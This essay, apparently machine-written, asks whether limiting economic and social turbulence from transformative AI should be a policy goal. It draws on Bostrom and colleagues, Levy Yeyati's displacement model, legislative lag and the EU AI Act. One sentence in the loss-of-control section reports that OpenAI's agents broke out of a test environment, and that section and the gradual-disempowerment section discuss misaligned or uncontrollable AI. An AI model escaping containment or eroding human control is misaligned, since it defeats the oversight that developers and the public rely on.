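# Should limiting economic and social turbulence from transformative AI be a policy goal?

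## What turbulence means and where the goal comes from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society enough to bring on "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy adopted this definition in 2016, and later noted that most people who encountered it took it to mean something much smaller. Open Philanthropy also charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Some alarming effects of AI would therefore not qualify as transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments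 but would still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

By 2026 many economists took seriously the possibility of a change of that size. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anton Korinek, one of the four economists who organised the statement, said in the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

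If Korinek is right, governments have to decide whether to try to make the transition less rough, whatever they think of the world that follows.

### A proposal written for superintelligence

Concern with the pace of change is far older than AI, and the economic historian Karl Polanyi emphasised it in writing about England. The clearest statement of it as an aim for AI policy is in a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, wrote the paper with the political scientist Allan Dafoe and with Carrick Flynn, a research manager there. The institute released it in December 2016 as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. The three revised it in 2018 as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which Oxford University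 Press published in a 2020 collection on the ethics of AI. A reader's comparison of the two versions, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, lists the main additions as an explicit account of the method and a fuller treatment of how governments should make decisions.

Bostrom and colleagues consider superintelligence, by which they mean general AI that greatly outstrips human minds. This is a more extreme scenario than transformative AI as such. They picture cheap machines that can do almost all human work, including scientific research, and economic growth that speeds up by several orders of magnitude. They assume this rather than argue for it, and ask what would follow for policy. But their case for limiting turbulence depends on change happening faster than institutions can adapt, not on machines being cleverer than people. A weaker technology that spread fast enough could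 also cause such change, though presumably to a lesser degree.

They wanted to give advice that a socialist, a libertarian and a self-interested company could all use, so they asked how the prospect of superintelligence should shift each outlook, without defending any ideology. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political outlook, and its arrow shows which way the new circumstances should shift it. Their example is economic equality. Someone who now gives equality a weight of *X* should, under special circumstances *Y*, give it a weight of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). The function *f* might simply add something to *X*. It might also change what the person ought to mean by equality, since some kinds of inequality could stop mattering in a very rich world while others became more important.

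The method works only if the arrows show some pattern. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if superintelligence had unrelated implications for every ideology, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table". They also leave out any advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, if each country gained a stronger reason to attack its neighbours, that would be a pattern of a kind, but advising countries to attack each other more would be useless.

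Applied to public order, the method implies that a conservative who already prizes stability and a libertarian who cares little for it should both care about it more than they did, though they will still disagree. The method indicates whether people should care more or less about an aim, but not by how much, and it does not rank one aim above another. It also assumes that the direction is the same for everybody, which is open to doubt for people who have little to lose from an upheaval.

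### The aim and its neighbours

Bostrom and colleagues list "non-turbulence" among the features a good policy should have, meaning that the path "avoids excessive efficiency losses from chaos and conflict." They also want political systems to "maintain stability and order, adapt successfully to change, and mitigate socially disruptive impacts."

"Efficiency" has its economic sense here. An outcome is inefficient if some alternative would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the first complaint against turbulence is that it is wasteful. People, firms and states gain a great deal from coordinating through agreements and long-range plans, which depend on the expectation that conditions will stay similar enough for the terms to make sense. When circumstances change very fast, old agreements weaken and planning becomes harder. Within a country, legislators may rush through bad rules,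 or write good ones that the technology has made obsolete by the time they apply. Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to be worse between countries, because international institutions are weaker, cultures share less, and a well-considered treaty or norm typically takes years or decades to develop. The resulting loss may be temporary hardship or a greater chance of a permanently worse outcome.

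Later in the paper they add that too much turbulence could "reduce the influence of human values on the future". So they are concerned about waste and also about collective influence, which is a society's ability to shape what happens to it through its institutions and agreements. They treat shifts in who holds wealth and power separately, under an aim they call continuity.

Non-turbulence is one of four efficiency aims, and it can conflict with each of the others. The clearest conflict is with expeditious progress, the aim of choosing policies that are likely to lead eventually to safe superintelligence and that also deliver AI products soon enough to help people now alive. Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would bring medicine that could defeat ageing. If the transition is calmer and slower, old people who hope to benefit from that medicine could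 die before it arrives.

AI safety, the aim of making sure that superintelligence behaves as its makers intend, mostly supports the goal of non-turbulence, since caution takes time, which helps people adjust. But the two goals can conflict. For example, if a company held back its systems for five years of testing and then released them all at once, the systems might be safer but the shock to the labour market might be larger.

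Conditional stabilization means taking drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, if nothing milder would avert a catastrophe. These measures would themselves overturn political arrangements very quickly.

Bostrom and colleagues do not say how to settle such conflicts. "Other things equal", they write, it is desirable that turbulence be "minimized or well-managed". Other aims can therefore outweigh this one, and governments could either slow the change or get better at absorbing it. Their recommendations on the process of government leave the same choice open, asking for either a capacity to decide and act very quickly or a capacity to moderate the pace of AI so that slower institutions can keep up.

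### Speed, size, unpredictability and loss

Turbulence means change so fast, large or unpredictable that people and institutions cannot adjust in time, together with the losses that follow. People arguing about AI often shift from one part of this definition to another.

Suppose machines will replace two million jobs in a country whose colleges, employers and job centres can retrain and place 200,000 displaced workers a year. That yearly figure is the country's adjustment capacity. If the jobs go evenly over 20 years, 100,000 people lose their work each year, and the system can place them all without delay. If the same two million jobs go evenly over five years, 400,000 people lose their work each year, twice the country's capacity. The queue then grows by 200,000 a year, reaches a million at the end of the fifth year, and takes another five years to clear. If workers are served in order,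 they wait two and a half years on average for a place, and the last to lose their jobs wait five.

The size of the change also matters. If machines had replaced only 200,000 jobs in total, the country could have coped with losing them all in a single year. Speed alone does no damage if capacity rises to match it. With 400,000 places a year, the five-year change would produce no queue, so it would be fast but not turbulent.

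Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, separates speed from size in the same way in a model of the labour market. AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve whose steepness is set by a parameter κ, and machines eventually take over a fixed share *ī* of all labour tasks. Total remaining displacement is *ī*(1 − *a*₀), where *a*₀ is the fraction of the change that has already happened at the start, so it does not depend on κ. The peak yearly flow of displaced workers is *ī*κ/4, which rises with κ. A faster transition therefore concentrates the same losses in fewer years. Levy Yeyati compares a path on which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level with one on which it takes 4.4 years. Displacement peaks at about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slower path and, by the same formula, at nearly 9 percent on the faster one.

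The fixed end point is a simplification. Over 20 years, voters, firms and inventors may make choices they would not have time to make in five, so a slower transition could also lead to a different outcome.

Unpredictability is itself harmful, but this model leaves that harm out because its workers foresee the whole path. Real workers don't, so a bookkeeper who loses her job in the third year may spend two years training as a translator, only for machines to take over translation in the sixth. Twenty years of unforeseen changes could leave more people stranded than ten years of changes announced well in advance. Legislators face a similar problem when a rule takes three years to write and the technology it covers changes every year.

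### Slowing the change or absorbing it

A government could reduce the losses in the five-year case in several ways. One is gradualism, which means spreading a change over more time without altering its end point. This would bring the five-year path closer to the 20-year one. Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* derives formulas for temporary taxes on trade and automation that start high and are then withdrawn, on the reasoning that gradual shocks do less short-run harm to people who cannot change jobs easily.

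Cushioning means protecting people's income and prospects without slowing anything. Two million jobs are still lost in five years, but the million people in the queue have money to live on and a place in a course to look forward to. Steering aims to reduce the number of jobs lost, perhaps from two million to one million, by using incentives and rules to favour AI that complements workers over AI that replaces them. The signatories of the July 2026 statement asked for incentives and institutions of this kind, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

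Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop AI capabilities or how fast anyone puts AI to use. It can serve gradualism, but pacing policies differ greatly. For example, someone could support a tax on automating particular jobs but oppose a limit on training more powerful models.

### How strong a goal

People who agree that turbulence is bad may still want quite different things from a government. For example, they might disagree about what a health minister should do about AI that could take over most of the work of reading medical scans.

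If limiting turbulence is a consideration, the minister counts the disruption to radiologists, training colleges and malpractice law against approving the system, but she still approves it if it would save enough lives.

If limiting turbulence is a constraint, no benefit can justify exceeding a set level of it. The rule might be that displacement in any year must stay below adjustment capacity. The minister would then have to stagger the introduction, however many lives an immediate one would save. Applying the rule requires knowing the capacity and forecasting the displacement, so errors in either would make the constraint less reliable.

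If limiting turbulence is a target, the government tries to reduce it and judges itself by how much it falls. Ministries would look for disruption to reduce even where the losses were already small, and officials would always have a reason to intervene.

The wording in Bostrom and colleagues supports the weakest of these. "Other things equal" implies that the goal is to be weighed against others, and "excessive" losses implies that some losses are tolerable. A strict constraint could also forbid the emergency measures that conditional stabilization, another item on their list, might require. In much of the later argument, supporters defend limiting turbulence as a consideration while critics attack it as a target.

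### Turbulence and loss of control

The best-known reason for slowing AI is that people may build systems they can no longer understand, correct or stop, which is a separate concern from turbulence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies what would happen if AI began to accelerate its own development. It lists these consequences of speed separately: the costs of economic transition, the lag of institutions, and the greater risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

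Perfectly obedient AI can still cause turbulence. If accounting software did exactly what its users asked and replaced most of a country's accountants in two years, the country would have serious trouble adjusting, even though the software was under control. A dangerous system might also escape its developers while employment was steady and parliaments were working normally. Solving the control problem would therefore remove one reason for slowing AI, but turbulence would still be a reason to slow it.

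The distinction also affects what to slow and how to use the time gained. Someone worried about control will mainly want to slow the development of the most capable models inside a few companies, and to use any time gained for safety research. Someone worried about turbulence will care more about how fast ordinary firms adopt AI, and will want to use the time for retraining and legislation.

In practice, calls to pace AI development can mix worries about controlling AI with worries about economic and social disruption. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to pace AI development. Their stated worry was progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke more broadly after his company's AI agents had broken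 out of a test environment. He told a podcast that pacing might be necessary to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Hardening would include better defences against rogue or criminal AI and, on a generous reading, better unemployment insurance. But evidence that AI is hard to control is not evidence that the labour market cannot keep up with it.

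### Five views

Some people want to limit turbulence because they fear that a society in upheaval loses the collective ability to decide where it is going. Others would slow job losses so that they come no faster than workers can find new jobs. A large group of economists would let the technology advance while governments protect incomes and favour AI that works alongside people. Those who put speed first think delay does more harm than turbulence, because it postpones cures and higher living standards and may give a rival country the lead. Some reject stability as a goal altogether, arguing that governments cannot tell harmful disruption from useful change and that the power to prevent upheaval tends to serve those who are already powerful.

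## The view that turbulence weakens collective control

Very fast change can make laws, treaties, budgets and wage agreements useless while leaving individuals, companies and armies as free to act as before. For people who care most about collective influence, this is the most serious harm from turbulence, because a society that loses control over its direction may not regain it, whereas a government can later compensate workers for a few bad years.

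### How agreements and laws fall behind

Bostrom and colleagues describe the mechanism in a single paragraph, which the following example illustrates. Suppose a hospital and a nurses' union sign a four-year contract that fixes the number of nurses on each ward. In the second year, AI monitoring lets two nurses watch a ward that used to need five. The contract still binds both sides, but the hospital would not sign it now and has a strong reason to look for loopholes. The union accepted small pay rises in exchange for secure staffing, and that security may now disappear when the contract ends.

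If this happens often, people stop making long-term agreements. The union asks for cash this year instead of guarantees for later years, and a ministry hesitates to build a training college whose first students will graduate in six years.

Laws have the same problem. Suppose a law takes three years to make, and legislators base it on how widely firms use AI when drafting starts. If AI use doubles every year, it will have grown eightfold by the time the law takes effect. If it doubles every four years, it will have grown by a factor of 2<sup>3/4</sup>, or about 1.7. In general, if a law takes *T* years and AI use doubles every *D* years, AI use grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*D*</sup>, which depends only on the ratio of the two times.

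The gap keeps widening after the law passes. If parliament starts revising the law the day it takes effect, the revision arrives three years later, when the old law is based on six-year-old facts. Over those six years, AI's reach has grown 64-fold in the fast case and 2.8-fold in the slow one.

Legislators can make laws less likely to become outdated by writing general rules. A rule that makes hospitals liable for harm done by their equipment would work about as well after an eightfold increase in the use of AI as before it, while a list of approved uses would not. But courts and regulators then have to settle the details of general rules, which also takes years.

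Legislators could also start earlier, but they would know less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that AI moves much faster than legislatures. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. But Amodei thinks detailed safety laws would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already feared that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He says the company had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety rules. When it fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, items that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks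 are missing from the list. A legislature usually can't rewrite its rules as quickly as a company can.

Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, hoping legislators could later use the evidence to write better rules. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules, and he worried that policymakers, though newly willing to act, were still at least a year behind the technology. He has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

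His account suggests that there is a period when legislators know enough to write a good law and it is still early enough for the law to work. Faster change shortens that period. Suppose the dangers of some use of AI become clear at a certain level of use, and it becomes too entrenched to regulate at four times that level. If use doubles every year, legislators have two years, so a law that takes three years to pass comes too late. If use doubles every four years, they have eight years, which is enough time to try again if the first law fails.

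International agreements do worst by this measure. If a treaty takes ten years to come into effect, AI's reach grows about a thousandfold in that time in the fast case, compared with less than sixfold in the slow one. Treaties are also weaker than laws once in force. Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, points out that no higher authority can make and enforce rules for the great powers, so any of them can reopen a bargain when its position improves. Rapid technical change keeps altering their positions.

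### Who decides when institutions are late

If a parliament takes three years to decide whether AI may assess claims for disability benefits, the benefits agency, which can buy a system in three months, will probably have decided already. By the time the law passes, the human assessors have found other jobs and the agency has rebuilt its records around the software. Parliament can still forbid the system, but this costs far more than it would have at the start. In the same way, slow legislatures lose influence to ministers and officials, slow governments to companies, and slow international bodies to the strongest states.

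Elections have a similar weakness. If AI's reach doubles every year, it grows sixteenfold during a four-year term, and whoever happens to be in power may make all the important decisions before voters can object.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a more extreme case. They expect that AI capable of doing research will bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they imagine the last century happening at that speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have taken 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

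Faster technological change causes trouble when people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast people think and talk, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a speedup in technology alone to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official procedures don't speed up automatically either. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

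These examples are illustrations more than evidence, and the missile crisis is a single case in which delay happened to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that people would struggle to make good decisions during rapid progress, not that it would be worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

They do give reasons to think some of the resulting mistakes would be permanent. A company or country with a temporary lead could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulations that rivals will later have to follow. By the time others understood why these things mattered, they might be unable to catch up.

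Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because the first fifth would do a country much more good than the last fifth. Both would gain from promising in advance that the winner will share. Once one has won, it has no reason to make the promise. If the race lasts 20 years, diplomats may have more than a decade to negotiate, but if it lasts two years they may have only months. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard, so extra time would not guarantee a deal.

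### From disorder to authoritarian rule

Turbulence can also weaken collective influence by making people want a different kind of government. Dafoe lists "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism" as one of four groups of extreme risks from AI. He suggests that AI could reduce workers' share of income and let a few stars take most of the earnings in many professions, which would erode the rough equality that democracy depends on. AI could also make public debate more polarised and easier to manipulate. As in earlier technological revolutions, these shocks could destabilise society and turn people towards radical alternatives. A dictatorship that took power this way could use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it.

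An earlier version of this list, in Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), did not include turbulence. It called the corresponding risk "robust totalitarianism" and described how lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to leaders. The later version adds an explanation of why a democracy might give way to authoritarian rule, and it makes the timing of an upheaval important. An upheaval that brings an authoritarian party to power for ten years is bad, but such governments have often fallen in the past. If the upheaval comes just as AI makes it possible to rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, the government might last much longer.

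Dafoe gives no probabilities for this sequence, and each step could fail. Unequal societies don't always become unstable, and unstable ones sometimes become more democratic. The closest test is how people voted and protested after earlier economic shocks.

Institutions also fail to adapt for reasons other than speed. Dafoe's example is out-of-copyright books, which libraries could offer everyone in digital form at little cost. A company was willing to scan them, but Congress has not managed to update copyright law to allow it. He argues that adaptation gets harder the further a new problem is from the work of any competent existing institution, and harder still when it involves a deep political conflict. Road safety agencies can probably learn to regulate self-driving cars, but no institution has comparable experience of regulating machines that do most of a country's office work, and a slower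 transition would not by itself create an institution that does.

### Governing in turbulent times

Public administration researchers, who have studied turbulence for years without focusing on AI, are more hopeful. Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Game Changer for Public Administration and Leadership?*, distinguish turbulent problems from merely complex ones. A turbulent problem involves surprising events that are inconsistent, unpredictable and uncertain. They recommend "robust" governance, in which officials keep pursuing an important goal or providing an important service through continual disruption by changing how they do it. For example, a school might move its lessons online during a pandemic.

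On this approach, governments should expect turbulence and get better at working through it. *Why we need bricoleurs to foster robust governance solutions in turbulent times* urges politicians, managers and front-line staff to improvise by combining elements of different styles of government. In *Robust governance in turbulent times*, ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, draws on Ansell, Sørensen and colleagues (2024) to advise managers to treat turbulence as normal and accept that improvisation will sometimes fail.

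This weakens the claim that rapid change must leave institutions helpless, but the same research also gives a reason to avoid constant upheaval. According to ANZSOG's summary of another article by Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing, officials can respond well in the short term only if they have built up resources, skills and knowledge over a long time. For example, a health ministry that had spent 15 years training epidemiologists could improvise in 2020, but a ministry can't build up expertise this way if the expertise it needs changes every 18 months.

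The pandemic was also an easier case than AI because nearly everyone wanted the virus gone, and no company or army gained a lasting advantage by spreading it. With AI, many of those causing the disruption benefit from it and will resist efforts to control it. And keeping services running is a more modest achievement than deciding together what sort of economy to have.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test because legislators wrote it while the technology was changing quickly. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write an essay, screen a job application or write code, depending on what the user asks.

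When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, national governments had already begun to add general-purpose systems to the EU's draft AI Act. They agreed their common position a week later but left most of the detail for afterwards. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of such models. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn because they preferred codes of conduct, and the dispute nearly stopped the law from passing. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a final session of more than a day. The Act came into force in August 2024, a little over three years after the Commission proposed it.

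The final text puts basic duties on developers of all general-purpose models and extra ones on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that figure without a new law, which suggests that legislators expected it to become outdated.

The technology overtook the original draft, and negotiators had to settle some of the most important provisions in about six months, which fits the argument well. But Europe still ended up with rules for the most powerful models, partly because its procedures were slow. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within 18 months, the law would have been out of date within weeks. Instead, the negotiations were still going on when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could rewrite the law before it took effect.

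The delays since then have less to do with the speed of AI progress. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bodies writing the technical standards had not finished, and companies and some governments were complaining about the cost of compliance. Late standards and business lobbying are common in European lawmaking and would have arisen with a slower technology too. But a 16-month delay does more damage when the technology changes a lot in that time.

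The case therefore supports a moderate version of the view. Fast change made the law worse and later than it might have been, but Europe kept control of the decision. The change was also much slower than the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind.

### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a smooth transition would threaten collective influence. If they are right, turbulence is not the main threat. They think people influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also because governments and companies need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep many of them reasonably content. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend.

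If AI gradually does more of this work, people become less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. This need not involve a crisis at any point. The economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and elections might take place on schedule, while AI systems advise politicians, draft the laws and carry them out. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that did not.

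Their argument also raises a problem for policies meant to keep the transition calm. Suppose a government responds to job losses by paying everyone a generous income from taxes on AI companies. That would prevent a lot of unrest, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. They would therefore have less power to make other demands.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out how people would respond. In the accounts by Kulveit and others, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and little counteracts this. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised for and against them. Jedlička expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming.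 Even smooth technological progress could therefore cause severe social turbulence.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could stop protests before they became effective. The disagreement is largely about whether people will notice and organise while governments still need their cooperation. A slower transition probably helps here, since it gives people more time. But Dafoe, discussing how competition can gradually erode human values, warns that slow changes, though perhaps easier to observe and manage, may not attract enough attention in time.

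A calm transition is therefore not enough to protect collective influence. People would also have to use the time to secure some lasting power, for example through legal limits on what officials may delegate to machines. Turbulence could still do harm. Kulveit and colleagues list regulators' slowness among the reasons companies would replace people with AI, and recommend faster democratic processes as part of the remedy.

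### Speeding institutions up

AI might itself make institutions faster, but this would help only if they sped up by more than the technology did. In the earlier arithmetic, AI's reach doubles yearly, so it grows eightfold while legislators spend three years on a law. If AI helps them finish the same law in one year, its reach only doubles in that time. Growth over the original three years would be similar if AI's reach doubled every four years instead. But if its reach now doubles every four months, it again grows eightfold before legislators finish the one-year law.

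There are good reasons to expect some improvement. AI can already summarise thousands of public comments and check a draft law for conflicts with existing ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope for AI forecasters that beat the best humans, and for AI negotiators that could discuss each side's secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. Such negotiators could help with treaties, where countries often fail to agree because neither side will reveal what it would accept.

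They doubt that this will be enough. Leaders still have to understand the advice, and they often choose advisers for their loyalty. Many procedures follow fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. If companies adopt new AI systems within weeks and ministries need two years to approve them, AI will widen the gap between them before it narrows it. Governments could change their purchasing rules well in advance, which would help even if the transition were slow.

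Some of the time institutions take also helps make their decisions collective. Amodei accepts that governments often move slowly for good reason, because their powers are so great. A public consultation gives people who would lose from a law a chance to find out about it, and a second reading gives members of parliament time to hear from them. AI can speed up drafting without much loss. But if it also drafts laws too complicated for anyone to read without help, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, parliament could keep pace with the technology while citizens became unable to follow what parliament was doing.

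## The view that displacement should be slowed

A country could keep full control of its laws and treaties and still suffer badly if people lost their jobs faster than they could find new ones. Some economists therefore want governments to spread displacement over more years, even if machines eventually take the same jobs. They disagree about why speed does harm. In some models the cause is a shortage of retraining places, while in others it is displaced workers' inability to borrow, or the fall in local spending when many people lose their pay at once. The cause matters because a government that can fix it directly has less reason to slow displacement.

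### How a queue turns speed into loss

Levy Yeyati works out the retraining argument. In his main case, AI eventually performs 35 percent of labour tasks, and a tenth of this change has already happened at the start. Displacement peaks in the eighth year on the slower, 14.6-year path and in the third year on the faster, 4.4-year path. On both paths, 31.5 percent of the workforce eventually loses a job.

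Displaced workers then have to retrain. With no queue, they would take about nine and a half months on average to finish a course and find work, a figure Levy Yeyati derives from US federal training records. But the economy can move at most *Z* people into new work each year, however many are waiting. When *U* people are in the queue, the number who succeed each year is

*Z*(1 − e<sup>−1.26*U*/*Z*</sup>).

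When the queue is short, the number of people who leave it each year is close to 1.26*U*, and a newcomer gets through almost as fast as if nobody else were there. When the queue is long, the number is close to the yearly capacity, *Z*, and a newcomer mostly makes everyone else wait longer. Levy Yeyati's main case sets *Z* at 2.6 percent of the workforce, equal to peak displacement on the slower path. At that capacity, the average wait would be about 17 months if the queue held steady at one year's worth of people, and about four years if it held steady at four years' worth.

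Some people won't wait that long. A 58-year-old clerk might be willing to take a nine-month course, but if she has to wait three years for it and then compete with thousands of other retrained clerks for the same jobs, she may claim a disability pension or retire early instead. In the model, a worker gets a chance to leave the labour force about once every three and a half years on average, and takes it if leaving is worth more to her than staying. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because it lengthens the queue for retraining and sends many retrained workers into the same jobs at once, which lowers wages in those jobs.

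On the slower path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. Levy Yeyati set this figure as an input by tuning the model to match a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers, in which about 4 percent of those under 35 and 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67 had left. The survey recorded people's status at a single point in time, so some of those who had left may have gone back to work later. He set how strongly people respond to a worse outlook using evidence that ten extra weeks of unemployment benefit reduce the share of long-term unemployed people who give up looking each month by about half a percentage point.

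The model adds the result for the faster path, where 26 percent of displaced workers leave the workforce for good. In a country with 100 million workers, 31.5 million lose their jobs on either path, but the number who never return to work is about 2.5 million on the slower path and about 8.2 million on the faster one.

### How large a gain would justify the faster path

Faster adoption also raises productivity sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large the eventual rise must be for the earlier benefit to cover the extra losses. To break even on market output, the value of what people produce for sale, labour productivity must rise by 12.0 percent. About 8.1 points of this make up for the work lost when people leave for good, and 3.8 points for the time people spend in the queue.

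The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2 percent, because people who stop working gain free time. Levy Yeyati values this time at 58 percent of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours. If free time is worth only 30 percent of earnings, the threshold rises to 9.5 percent. These thresholds are one-off increases in the level of productivity, not annual growth rates. The highest of the three outside estimates he uses for comparison is 9.4 percent, which is above the 7.2 percent welfare threshold but below the output threshold.

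The thresholds also depend on how many people the economy can place each year:

| Capacity (% of workforce per year) | Break-even gain for welfare | Break-even gain for market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

As a country's capacity to retrain workers falls, the gain needed to justify speeding up first rises, then falls again when capacity is very low. It falls because so many workers already give up on the slower path that extra speed drives out fewer more. A low threshold can therefore mean either that a country copes well or that it copes terribly at any speed. If a government improved its retraining from very poor to poor, speeding up would do more harm than before, because fewer workers would give up on the slower path and more could be driven out by the extra speed.

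These thresholds are small compared with the gains that people expect from transformative AI. If AI doubled labour productivity, the 100 percent gain would be about fourteen times the welfare threshold and would easily justify the faster path. Doubling the speed again, so that adoption took only 2.2 years, would require a gain of 11.0 percent. AI that doubled productivity would probably displace more than 35 percent of labour, which would raise the threshold, but not by nearly enough to change the conclusion in the cases Levy Yeyati tries. With 45 percent of tasks automated, the threshold is 9.9 percent.

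So anyone who expects enormous gains from AI cannot use this model as it stands to argue for the slower path. But the model adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so a dollar lost by a laid-off clerk counts the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder. With a 100 percent gain, there would be plenty of money to compensate the clerk, and the argument would be about whether anyone actually does. Passing the test also shows only that a 4.4-year transition is better than a 14.6-year one, and a six-year transition might be better than both.

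The weakest part of the model is the capacity figure, which Levy Yeyati assumes because nobody has measured it. For a workforce the size of America's, his main case implies a capacity of more than four million people a year. The main US federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most displaced workers find new jobs without a federal course, so the programme's size is a poor guide to the true limit.

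Capacity could also grow, but Levy Yeyati finds that growth of 5 percent a year lowers the welfare threshold only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. The small effect makes sense because displacement on the faster path peaks after little more than two years, when capacity would be only about 12 percent higher. AI tutors might expand training much faster, but they would not create more vacancies for the people they trained.

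### Why employers would move too early

Employers who lay people off during a wave of displacement make it harder for other displaced workers to retrain, but don't count that loss when deciding. Drivers who join a crowded road at rush hour similarly ignore the delay they cause others. At the peak of the slower path, each additional displaced worker causes a total loss worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker bears 1.22 years of this, and the other 1.29 years fall on everyone else who needs the same retraining capacity.

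If the employer waits five years, the cost to other people falls from 1.29 to 0.46 years of earnings. Levy Yeyati discounts all these figures back to the start of the transition at 4 percent a year, but discounting alone would only lower the cost to about 1.06. Most of the fall occurs because the queue eases.

This means that even an employer who fully compensated the people it laid off could automate too early. Suppose a firm gains one year of average earnings per worker by automating now instead of in five years. Waiting would reduce the worker's own loss by 0.46 years of earnings, so a firm that paid for this loss would still gain by automating now. But waiting would reduce the total loss by 1.29 years of earnings, so society would be better off if the firm waited.

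This is the same kind of argument economists make for taxing pollution, and it doesn't depend on special sympathy for workers. But it assumes that nobody else benefits when a firm automates early. Early adopters often show other firms how to use a technology, which is a reason to encourage them. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge in *Optimal Gradualism* that this may justify a subsidy, in which case any tax would offset only part of the subsidy.

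Another remedy is to place displaced workers in jobs faster. If the economy could place twice as many people each year, the cost to others at the peak would fall from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31.

### Workers who cannot borrow

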